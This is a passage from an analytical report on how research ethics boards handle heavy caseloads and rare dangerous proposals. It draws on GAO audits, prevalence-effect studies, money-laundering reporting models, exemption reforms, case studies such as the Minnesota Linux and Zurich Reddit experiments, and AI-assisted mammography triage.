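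Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month. If they did nothing else and each worked 150 hours a month, they had about 45 minutes for each one, which is enough time to notice that a company calling itself Phake Medical Devices had listed a mailbox as its research site. The director of OHRP said the office would need more staff to judge whether boards were adequate. But HHS officials also told Kutz that they would not consider more checking worthwhile even if they had the resources. If they meant it, HHS would have missed Trooper, the dog, even with a smaller caseload.

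### What federal inspections can show

Regulators could check whether high caseloads dilute review by comparing what inspectors find at busy and quiet boards. In its 2023 review of federal oversight, GAO found that the caseload figures were not reliable enough for this comparison. One organization had added up the protocols at its eight boards and reported the total for each board, so it appeared to have eight times its real caseload. GAO identified 96 organizations, with 301 boards in total, that had reported identical numbers for each of their boards. OHRP does not verify the figures, although both it and the FDA use them to help choose which boards to inspect.

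The US Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, each year covering less than 1% of the ethics boards it oversees. Only three or four of its roughly 21 staff worked on compliance.

The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found violations by the board in 52% of its 29 routine inspections. The gap is hard to interpret because the agencies classify violations differently and OHRP did so few routine inspections. But OHRP's inspections are also more thorough. Its staff review 30 to 50 protocols and attend one or two meetings, whereas an FDA inspection covers up to three protocols. OHRP has good reason to attend meetings, since it missed the problem at Johns Hopkins when it relied on documents.

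Even a thorough inspection mostly measures compliance. In its more serious letters to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board can keep perfect minutes and still approve a dangerous study, as Coast's records of its vote on the gel show.

GAO's figures give some support to the commercial explanation. The FDA took official action after 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% overall. The rate was 10% for boards attached to private organizations such as research foundations. But these figures don't separate the effects of money and caseload, because independent boards are often very busy. They made up 2% of registered boards in 2021 and reviewed 48% of the drug research in the FDA records that GAO analyzed.

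Independent boards were also faster in GAO's small sample. Two of them took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Experts told GAO that independent boards meet more often and have more money to pay members and hire staff. A board with those advantages can be quick without being careless, so Coast's 48-hour votes don't prove bad reviewing by themselves, and the chair's failure to read the protocol is much better evidence of it.

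It is sometimes unclear whether a board has failed. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 hospitals and other sites compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature infants. Both levels were within the pediatric guidelines of the time. More infants died in the lower-oxygen group, while more in the higher-oxygen group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the risk of death. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it worked out how boards should define "reasonably foreseeable", which a lighter caseload would not have made clear to the board's members. It was still finalizing guidance in January 2023.

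GAO recommended that HHS bring together boards, researchers and others to find ways to measure how well boards protect people, possibly including mock proposals, and HHS agreed. The Inspector General had made a similar recommendation in 1998.

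## Why rare dangerous proposals are missed among many safe ones

Coast reviewed only about 71 studies a year and still approved a dangerous fake, so a board can miss a hazard even without a long queue. One possible reason is that dangerous proposals are rare, and people who have read hundreds of safe ones may stop expecting them. Safe proposals also set off false alarms, and reviewers who have investigated many of these may not take the next warning seriously. Both problems could persist even if every reviewer had plenty of time.

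### How often a warning is right

Suppose that one person reads every proposal first and flags some of them for a closer look. The share of flags that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of proposals that are dangerous, s is the reader's sensitivity, and f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of safe proposals that the reader flags by mistake. The top of the fraction is the dangerous proposals with a flag, and the bottom is all the proposals with a flag.

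The table shows this calculation for 10,000 proposals and a reader who flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The last row assumes that someone spends two hours following up each flag.

| | 1% dangerous | 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals | 100 | 10 |
| Real flags | 90 | 9 |
| False flags | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are real | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Follow-up hours per dangerous proposal found | 13 | 113 |

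The reader is equally accurate in both columns. Dangerous proposals are ten times rarer in the second, but follow-up work falls by only 13% because most of it was already spent on false alarms. To bring the share of flagged proposals that are dangerous back to 15.4%, the reader would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% without missing more dangerous proposals.

The reader catches 90% of the dangerous proposals either way, so the formula alone doesn't predict more misses. They could come from the second step, because whoever follows up the flags in the right-hand column sees about 55 false ones for every real one and may start closing them quickly.

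Banks also have to find rare cases among many harmless ones. Their software flags transactions that look like money laundering, and over 98% of these alerts can be false, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022). A detector as accurate as the hypothetical reader would produce that share of false alerts if roughly one transaction in 900 were laundering.

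### Targets that seldom appear

The formula treats sensitivity as fixed, but people's sensitivity tends to fall when targets become rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with an artificial luggage-search task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People doing such tasks can usually look at each image for as long as they like, so a deadline doesn't explain the misses.

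*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later work found the low-prevalence effect in trained airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce it, including making people respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare targets, and that these bursts also raised false alarms.

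People might miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare either because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects or because they demand stronger evidence before saying "yes". The second explanation fits most of the experiments. When targets are rare, searchers find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, and they say "no" faster.

Demanding more evidence is often sensible. In the standard theory of such decisions, an ideal searcher says "yes" only when the evidence is more than

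((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely with a target present as without one. If both errors cost the same, the bar is 1 when half of the bags contain a weapon and 99 when 1% do. But if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the bar at 1% is only about 0.1, so the searcher should flag even a bag that looks somewhat safer than average. The trouble comes when people adjust to how often they see targets and not enough to what a miss would cost.

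*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people performed when targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials and when they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift in willingness was about as large in professionals as in novices.

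The true shift may be smaller. Reported shifts tended to be larger in small studies, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the experiments also used targets in 2% to 5% of trials, but targets are often rarer in real screening. In North America, for example, radiologists can expect three or four cancers among every 1,000 women they screen, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

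Some misses happen because people stop searching too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who rarely find anything look at fewer of the objects in each bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says that people in some experiments may simply have got into the habit of pressing the "no" button.

### Radiologists at work

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

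The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic, while the six in the laboratory missed 12% on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected to find something.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in the consequences of a false alarm as well as in the number of cancers. A false alarm in the laboratory sent nobody for more tests, so the readers could say "yes" more freely. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. This reply addresses differences in effort but leaves open whether the consequences of a false alarm affected the results.

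A stricter standard doesn't fully explain the results either. If the radiologists had kept the same ability and only become strict enough to miss 30% of cancers, they should have raised false alarms on about 10% of the healthy cases, under the usual bell-curve model. The actual rate was 20% in the clinic, compared with 27% in the laboratory. The radiologists may therefore also have been worse at reading mammograms in the clinic, perhaps because of interruptions or tiredness. This estimate is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases.

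Even so, this is better evidence than any simulated luggage search by volunteers, because the readers were experts and did not know which cases were planted. Evans and colleagues also cite evidence that rarity affects experts who screen for cervical cancer.

### When people get no feedback

In many laboratory experiments, participants learn after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback usually confirms a "no" answer, which probably strengthens the habit of saying "no". Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback increased the shift toward "no" answers by nearly one standard deviation, though the estimate is imprecise. In two of the experiments they review, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells, the shift disappeared without feedback.

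Committees hardly ever get the immediate feedback that laboratory participants get, and a board that approves a study may never learn whether it was right to. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how much rarity causes committee members to miss dangerous proposals. But radiologists don't find out straight away whether a "no" was correct either, and the ones Evans and colleagues tested still missed 30%.

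Rarity can also have the opposite effect and cause false alarms. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. Telling them to be consistent, and even paying them for it, didn't stop this.

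The same group then asked 84 Harvard students to act as IRB members and approve or reject 240 short proposals each. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals stayed at about a third. For the rest, it fell from a third to about 4%, and by the end these students were rejecting more of the doubtful proposals than they had at the start. In one doubtful proposal, researchers would tell people that a plant relieved itching when the plant actually caused it.

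This experiment comes closest to testing research reviewers directly, and it supports critics who expect boards to scrutinize safe work too much. On a real board, such a change would add to the over-review that fear already encourages. The extra objections would take up time, but the change would not make members miss obviously dangerous proposals.

But the participants were students with no training as reviewers, and they had about 25 words on each proposal and no colleagues to debate it with. They could only approve or reject, whereas a real board usually asks for changes. They also judged whether a study was acceptable, not whether it contained a hazard that nobody had mentioned. The professionals in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined were radiologists and airport screeners, so those studies don't show how trained research reviewers would perform. GAO tested real boards with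 a fake device but did not vary how often they saw dangerous proposals.

### How bigger fines can make reports less useful

The prevalence effect concerns the person who searches, but warnings can also lose their value because of the people who send them. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they see a transaction that might involve a crime. Most other countries require a similar report, often called a suspicious transaction report. The US reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which lets investigators search them.

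In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) modeled how heavier fines for failing to report could make the reports worthless.

1. A bank looks at each transaction and forms an impression that is right 90% of the time. If 1% of transactions are laundering, the base-rate formula gives an 8.3% chance of laundering for one that looks suspicious and a 0.11% chance for one that looks normal.
2. The government can't see the bank's impression. It sees only whether the bank filed a report.
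3. If the government proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.
4. The bank files whenever the expected fine exceeds the cost of filing. Suppose that filing costs $50 and the government would uncover laundering in 10% of the unreported cases. It then pays to report a suspicious transaction once the fine exceeds $6,000, and to report a normal-looking one once it exceeds about $446,000.
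5. With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports only what looks suspicious, and each report tells the government that the chance of laundering is 8.3%. With a fine of $1 million, it reports everything, and a report says only that the chance is 1%, which the government knew already.

The result is the same in the full model, where monitoring customers also costs the bank money and the government chooses how hard to investigate. With very high fines, the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would if banks filed no reports, and everyone still pays for the paperwork.

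Takáts concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more when the harm is greater, which already raises the bank's chance of being caught, so adding a large fine would push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts also suggested charging banks a fee for each report, so that false alarms would cost them money.

### Do banks really cry wolf?

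Takáts found that US figures fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting these reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed more and more reports, but federal prosecutions for money laundering fell after 1999. The timing of the fines is a problem for the model, because prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN began to levy them. But other laundering penalties had been rising since 1996, and FinCEN itself complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves.

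Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, studied 28 European Union countries. Between 2006 and 2014, the number of reports per person more than doubled in the typical country. Countries with more reports later had more money-laundering convictions, and convictions also tended to rise when a country's reports rose. But after the researchers controlled for trends common to all the countries, the link was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore found no clear benefit from the extra reports, though it did not show that they did harm. Reports may also help to convict people of other crimes, which the study did not count.

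Research on Italian banks is mixed. Jensen and colleagues cite work by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues suggesting that Italian bankers are likely to report too many transactions as suspicious. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that the authorities had inspected with banks they had not. They found that inspections led banks to file more high-quality reports as well as more poor ones. The total increased most when the authorities followed up with a reprimand or a penalty.

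That counts against the idea that any added pressure produces a flood of useless reports. It is still consistent with the model, in which fines improve reporting up to a point and worsen it only beyond that, because Italian penalties may have been below that point. The model is hard to test without knowing where the point lies, and nobody outside a bank can observe how suspicious its staff really were.

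### Millions of reports, and how many get used

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total averages about 13,000 reports a day.

It's difficult to say how many of the alerts that banks review matter. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The group's members pay for this system, so they have reason to stress the waste. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank,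 so the inquiry rate may miss some useful reports.

The figures look much better from the investigators' side. FinCEN says that in 88.6% of the cases the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject already appeared in at least one report of some kind from a bank or other business. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with such a report, so the reports more often helped with a case than started one. About 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the year's total, named subjects of the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists. Other agencies use the reports too, so the share that helps someone must be higher.

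About nine in ten of the roughly 1,400 people who answered FinCEN's user survey found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show. In an earlier survey, reported in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of personnel at six federal agencies said they used bank reports in investigations.

The evidence is better for a simpler document, the currency transaction report, which banks must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Investigators using FinCEN's portal opened about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The volume is high because the government set the trigger in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation, not because banks file out of caution. GAO calculated that an adjusted trigger, about $73,000 in 2023, would have removed at least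 90% of the reports each year since 2014. A fixed threshold can therefore let in more and more harmless cases even if no one intends it to.

Nobody has good data on outcomes. Law enforcement tells FinCEN little about how it uses the reports banks file, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), and banks in turn hear little about them. FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April to make banks focus on giving investigators useful information instead of on technical compliance. Treasury officials complained that the present system too often measures success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

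### How much of this applies to committees

A low rate of use is less damaging for bank reports than it would be for a committee. An investigator searches the database for a suspect's name and never sees the millions of other reports. A committee must decide on every proposal it receives, so each unnecessary one takes up some of its time.

In another respect, committees are better off than the government in the model, because a research proposal comes with a full description of the work. A bank's report in the model is only a yes or no, so if the bank reports everything, the government can't tell which reports matter. Even if cautious researchers submit every harmless project, a reviewer can still find the dangerous one by reading the proposals.

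False alarms can also be expensive for the scientist who raises them. Under the July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, flagging a safe project leads to an extra analysis and a delay, which work much like the fee that Takáts proposed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the delay costs the laboratory $20,000, that the government catches half of the dangerous projects that scientists wrongly deny are dangerous, and that each one caught costs the laboratory $2.5 million in funding. The scientist then does best to flag a project only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1.6%. Under these assumptions, scientists wouldn't flag everything, and the greater worry is that nobody would flag a project with a 1% chance of being dangerous.

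Reading a protocol can take hours, unlike scanning an image, so a habit of pressing "no" too fast can't explain much. But a reviewer still has to decide when to stop looking, and someone who expects to find nothing will probably stop sooner. At Johns Hopkins, the evidence that hexamethonium could damage the lungs was in published reports, not in the application. Committee members would have had to be somewhat suspicious to look for it, and a long run of safe studies gives them little reason to be.

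Unlike baggage screeners, committees receive a description of the risks from the researchers themselves. An application to study Ebola names the virus on its first page, so reviewers will notice it even if most other applications involve harmless bacteria. Rarity matters more for hazards that the researcher failed to notice or chose to play down. These are presumably rarer than declared hazards, so reviewers get less practice at finding them.

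Having several reviewers might help. If two members each miss 30% of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of hazards will get past both. But people who have read the same run of safe proposals probably share expectations, so they will tend to miss the same things. In the laboratory, having two people search together was among the remedies that failed. A committee can ask a worried member for reasons, which those pairs had less need to do. But one member's complacency can also spread to the others, as when Coast's chair voted for the fake device on a colleague's recommendation.

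When a committee receives many more safe proposals, it has less time for each proposal, and dangerous ones become a smaller share of the total. Either change could cause it to miss more planted hazards in its busy season, so the effect of reduced time is hard to measure on its own. To separate the two effects, an investigator could add safe proposals and enough reviewing hours to keep the time per proposal the same. If the committee still missed more hazards, rarity would be the more likely cause, and hiring more reviewers would not fix the problem.

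## Ways of reducing the load, and what each lets through

If a long run of safe proposals takes up reviewers' time and makes them less suspicious, the obvious remedy is to keep most of those proposals from going to the full committee, though some dangerous ones will then miss full review as well.

Suppose a committee that reviews everything briefly catches a share b of the dangerous proposals. If it sorts the proposals first and gives a longer review only to the ones it flags, it catches

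s × c

where s is the sensitivity of the sorting step and c is the share of flagged dangerous proposals that the longer review catches. Triage does better when s × c is greater than b, so s has to exceed b / c. If brief review catches 70% and longer review 90%, the sorting step must flag at least 78% of the dangerous proposals. The table follows 100 dangerous proposals through a committee with those catch rates.

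| Number flagged | Number caught | Compared with brief review of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 25 fewer |
| 78 | 70 | No change |
| 90 | 81 | 11 more |
| 100 | 90 | 20 more |

Perfect sorting catches only 20 more dangerous proposals, while very bad sorting can catch 70 fewer. Sorting can be less accurate and still help a badly rushed committee. If the committee's brief reviews catch only 45% of dangerous proposals, sorting needs to flag just half of them to do as well. A quiet committee whose ordinary reviews catch 85% would need to flag 94%, so it will probably let more dangerous proposals through if it adopts triage just to save time.

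Sorting also doesn't need to be as sensitive if the unflagged proposals still get a light review. If one member's quick reading would catch 40% of the dangerous proposals that sorting missed, the required sensitivity drops from 78% to 60%. This is a reason to prefer delegated review to exemption. NIH's 2026 draft would allow delegated review for biosafety committees.

The committee must still have enough time for the longer reviews, though. A committee with 500 proposals and 1,000 hours has two hours for each. If sorting takes 15 minutes per proposal and flags 100 of them, each flagged proposal can have almost nine hours. If an overcautious sorter flags 300, each gets less than three, which is not much more than the original two. Members might also spend the extra hours polishing consent forms, as critics who blame fear would predict. Then c would be no higher than b, and even perfect sorting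 would catch no more hazards than before.

### Exempting more research

The biggest test of exemption so far is the revised Common Rule, or 2018 Common Rule, which institutions had to follow from January 2019. It aimed to protect research subjects better and to reduce burden, delay and ambiguity for investigators (Federal Register, 2017). It increased the number of exempt categories from six to eight and ended the routine yearly review of studies approved by delegated review. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* explains that a survey collecting sensitive answers along with people's names can now be exempt if a board member finds its privacy safeguards adequate, a check called limited review.

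Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, compared the years before and after the change at more than 100 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) research facilities. The VA audits its own research every year, which is unusual, so it has figures that most universities lack.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt share of active protocols | 6.1% | 6.2% | 21.9% |
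| Share of audited protocols that needed yearly review | 83.2% | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Serious, unexpected harms related to the research, per 100 audited protocols | 0.39 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Missing or unsigned consent, per 10,000 documents audited | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The reform reduced the load. The number of exempt protocols rose from 960 to 3,170. If the audited protocols were typical, boards were also doing at least 6,000 fewer yearly reviews by 2024, or a little over one fewer a week at each facility.

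Tsan also concludes that the new rule impaired the protection of research subjects, because missing consent became four times as common between 2016 and 2024. But most of that increase had happened by 2018, before the rule applied. The rate then fell, jumped to 39 per 10,000 in 2021, and fell again. The study had no comparison group and the period included a pandemic, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the rule. Two of the other measures also got worse. Missing permission to use health records rose from 0.56% to 0.85%, and a few investigators kept working after their approval had lapsed.

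The row on serious harms matters more for dilution. One purpose of the revision was to let boards concentrate on high-risk studies. If surveys had been taking attention away from drug trials, one might expect fewer people to come to harm once the surveys had left the boards' caseload, but the rate varied without a statistically significant trend.

This is evidence against expecting much from exemption, but it isn't strong. Auditors found only 13 to 39 such harms a year. Tsan told Kusterbeck, who writes about research ethics for a trade publication, that most of them result from investigators' errors or failure to follow the rules, which a more careful review might not prevent. The count also includes only harms that a board had assessed. Boards don't normally follow exempt studies, so an injury in a dangerous study that was wrongly exempted might never appear in the table.

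Many institutions have been slow to use the new freedom. Adrienne Bonilla, who oversees research compliance at the University at Albany, told Young, another trade journalist, that institutions worry about liability and other matters outside the board's control. *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* describes another administrator who found that the staff used much the same process for exempt and delegated studies, and decided that this was fine. It may well be fine for the participants, but an exemption saves an office little time if the staff handle the file the same way.

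### Letting researchers classify their own studies

Exemption would save much more time if researchers could decide for themselves that they qualify. This seems to be legal, but federal guidance discourages it. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reforming the IRB in Experimental Fashion* (2019) that the federal office for research protections permits and even encourages it. The office has stated that the regulations don't require anyone except the investigator to be involved. But its guidance recommends that the investigator not make the decision, which is why University of Oregon staff still check every claim, according to the university's *Exempt Review Changes*.

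The best trial of it used an online questionnaire, or "wizard", built from the federal office's flowcharts. Between 2014 and 2017, ten universities submitted 542 studies to the wizard and, separately, to their ethics boards. Investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that the wizard fully processed 264 of the studies and agreed with the board on 81% of those. It set aside many of the others for reasons such as involving children or prisoners, or because the investigator seemed confused about what counts as research.

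The association suggests that actual agreement might have been as high as 94%. That figure excludes at least ten cases in which a university was stricter than the law requires, and up to 23 in which investigators had misunderstood the categories. Excluding the ten is reasonable, but the 23 should count as errors, because a researcher who misunderstands the categories in a pilot will also misunderstand them in real use, when nobody is checking. Counting them as errors lowers agreement to about 85%.

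Even a reliable agreement rate wouldn't show whether the wizard is safe. If only ten of the 264 studies had needed a board's review, the wizard could have exempted all ten and still agreed with the boards 96% of the time. The break-even rule requires the wizard's sensitivity, but the association doesn't report how many of the disagreements were studies that the wizard wrongly exempted. It does report a serious weakness in how the wizard screened for sensitive information, such as drug use or crimes, when the data could identify people. The designers then added questions that send such studies to a board. The revised version should miss less but send more work back to the boards.

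Ben-Shahar planned to test a similar tool at Chicago by randomly assigning researchers to a short web form or to ordinary review. Anyone who answered "yes" to a question on the form, such as whether the study involved children, would go to the board. The university would then compare delays, costs, complaints, data breaches and harm to subjects. The experiment had not begun by December 2019, and no results seem to have appeared since. Chicago's biomedical board, which was not the board the plan was meant for, still tells researchers to wait for its notice before starting exempt work, according to the University of Chicago's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) and Submission Guidance*.

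Random assignment would have removed most of the doubts about the VA figures, but the experiment would have been much better at measuring delay than harm. If something went wrong in 0.5% of reviewed studies, and self-classification doubled that rate, the university would need about 4,700 studies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. At 1,000 studies a year, filling both groups would take more than nine years, so several universities would have to run the experiment together.

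The most recent national proposals are more cautious than Ben-Shahar's. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) offers 53 options and recommends matching the strictness of rules to the level of risk. None of its 16 options for research on human subjects would let researchers decide their own exemptions. The closest is an interactive tool that would tell them which regulations apply to a study. The committee behind the proposals admits that simpler processes will probably mean managing certain risks "differently or to a lesser degree". It also suggests piloting new methods first, through the same partnership of agencies and universities that tested the wizard.

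### What the Minnesota and Zurich boards decided

The ethics boards for two notorious experiments did not approve them with little scrutiny as low-risk studies, though it looks that way at first. The actual failures are more instructive.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, wanted to show how easily someone could sneak a security flaw into open-source software. They sent small changes to the volunteers and professionals who maintain Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Each change appeared to fix a minor problem but could also introduce a hidden bug. Three of the changes were faulty, and the developers accepted none of the three. The developers had not agreed to take part, and when they found out, they were furious and banned the whole university from contributing.

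The researchers did not ask the ethics board beforehand because they did not consider the project human research, according to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*. They asked only after a major computer security conference had accepted their paper and people had complained about its summary online. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction. It did not find that the risk was low. The conference, IEEE S&P (2021), later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail about the experiment.

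The conference's organizers nevertheless treated the decision as reassurance and kept the paper. One of the four reviewers had earlier briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but all four recommended acceptance, so the program committee never discussed the paper at its meeting. Skipping discussion of papers that every reviewer likes is a sensible way to save time when judging quality but a poor way to find hazards, because an excellent paper can still be dangerous. When the committee later looked closely, its members exchanged more than 170 comments and concluded that the researchers could have learned as much from a simulated project. The authors withdrew the paper before a vote on retracting it.

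From 2022 the conference planned to have an ethics committee review any paper that an author or reviewer flagged, even if a university board had already approved the work. That adds a second chance to catch a problem, but only if someone flags the paper. Wu and Lu might not have flagged theirs, since they didn't think they were studying people.

Michael Oakes, Minnesota's incoming head of research, thought the computer science department should oversee such work instead of the ethics board, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). His view has some merit, because an ethics board may know nothing about software and is supposed to consider harm to participants, while a bug in Linux could harm millions of other people. But colleagues in the same department may overlook the same risks as the researchers.

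The Zurich board did see the problem with a study that University of Zurich researchers ran between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers used AI to post comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without the users' knowledge. A moderator told Retraction Watch that some of the AI accounts posed as a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

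A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024 as one of four related studies, according to Swissinfo, and it was the only one that used AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. But its advice was not legally binding, a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers went ahead without the users' consent and broke the platform's guidelines, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

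Under the break-even rule, the Zurich committee's sorting worked, and its longer review counts as catching nothing because the committee could not stop the study. A smaller caseload would not have changed that, or helped at Minnesota, where the board decided from a description with little detail that it did not need to review the study. But a reform that sends fewer studies to boards would make mistakes like Minnesota's more common, because it relies more on researchers to recognize when they need a review.

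### Sorting by software

Breast screening provides much better evidence about triage, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the highest-scoring scans and one read the rest. In interim results, triage reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that about one scan in eight got a second reading.

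Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, 2026). Radiologists working with the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pairs of radiologists, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance.

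So reviewers can cut their work by almost half and miss fewer dangerous cases. But the software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the radiologists had help finding cancers as well as fewer readings to do, and the trial can't separate the two effects. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial supports lighter review of low-risk cases much more than it supports no review. Screening also still missed almost a fifth of the cancers.

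Language models could similarly read each written proposal before the staff do and flag missing information or possible hazards. The National Academies favors using AI to automate parts of compliance, though it warns that complicated or interdisciplinary studies may still need a person to interpret the rules. Running a model over an application costs very little, and most of the expense would come from following up its false alarms.

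A good test of a screening model would mix proposals with known hazards among safe ones and report the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately. Agreement with a board's past decisions would be a poor measure, because a model that matched the Johns Hopkins boards perfectly would have approved the hexamethonium study. Performance should also depend heavily on whether the model reads only the application or searches more widely. A model given only the form that Minnesota's board received would have lacked the same details as the board. A model that searched the medical literature might well have found the published warnings about hexamethonium.

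### Caps on cases per reviewer

A committee can also protect reviewing time by limiting how much work each reviewer takes on. US laboratories have done this for decades with Pap tests. Under federal rules, a person who screens Pap test slides for signs of cervical cancer may examine at most 100 in 24 hours, and must spread that many over at least eight hours. That allows just under five minutes per slide. Congress ordered a limit in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners were missing cancers.

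A caseload cap prevents a committee from quietly shortening its reviews when its caseload rises. The committee must hire people or let the queue grow, which makes the staff shortage visible. That visibility is an advantage for safety, but it makes caps unpopular.

Slides are also much more alike than research proposals. If the cap counted proposals, researchers could combine several experiments into one application, and reviewers would have reason to pick the short ones. Counting hours would work better, although somebody would have to estimate them in advance. Either kind of cap guarantees only that reviewers have time, which Coast's board probably already had. It would not reduce the prevalence effect, because hazards would be just as rare among fewer proposals.

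### Planted cases and random audits

None of these remedies shows a committee whether it has started to miss more. Planted proposals could, as GAO's undercover test showed on a very small scale, but a single committee can't learn much from a few of them. If it catches seven out of ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Investigators would need about 60 planted proposals at busy boards and another 60 at quiet ones to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%. If each took 20 hours of members' combined time, the total would be 2,400 hours, which is a lot for one university but not for a national program.

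Somebody would also have to write convincing fake cases. Members who recognize them will treat them as a test, and the results will then overstate how well the committee normally performs, just as radiologists did better in Evans and colleagues' laboratory than in their own clinic. Planted cases can contain only the hazards that their designers thought of, so a committee could catch every one and still miss a new kind of danger.

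Random audits of real decisions don't require fakes. They would suit exempt research especially well, because there are many files and each is quick to recheck. If 2% of exemptions were mistakes, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking that sample would take 150 hours at an hour per file. At a university with 2,100 exempt studies a year, roughly Indiana's rate, finding no mistakes in the sample would be fairly reassuring about the error rate, but as many as 40 studies could still have been wrongly exempted. Audits also come after the decision, so a study may already have caused harm. The national board for dangerous pathogen research will face the same limits if it uses its power to audit up to a quarter of researchers' denials.

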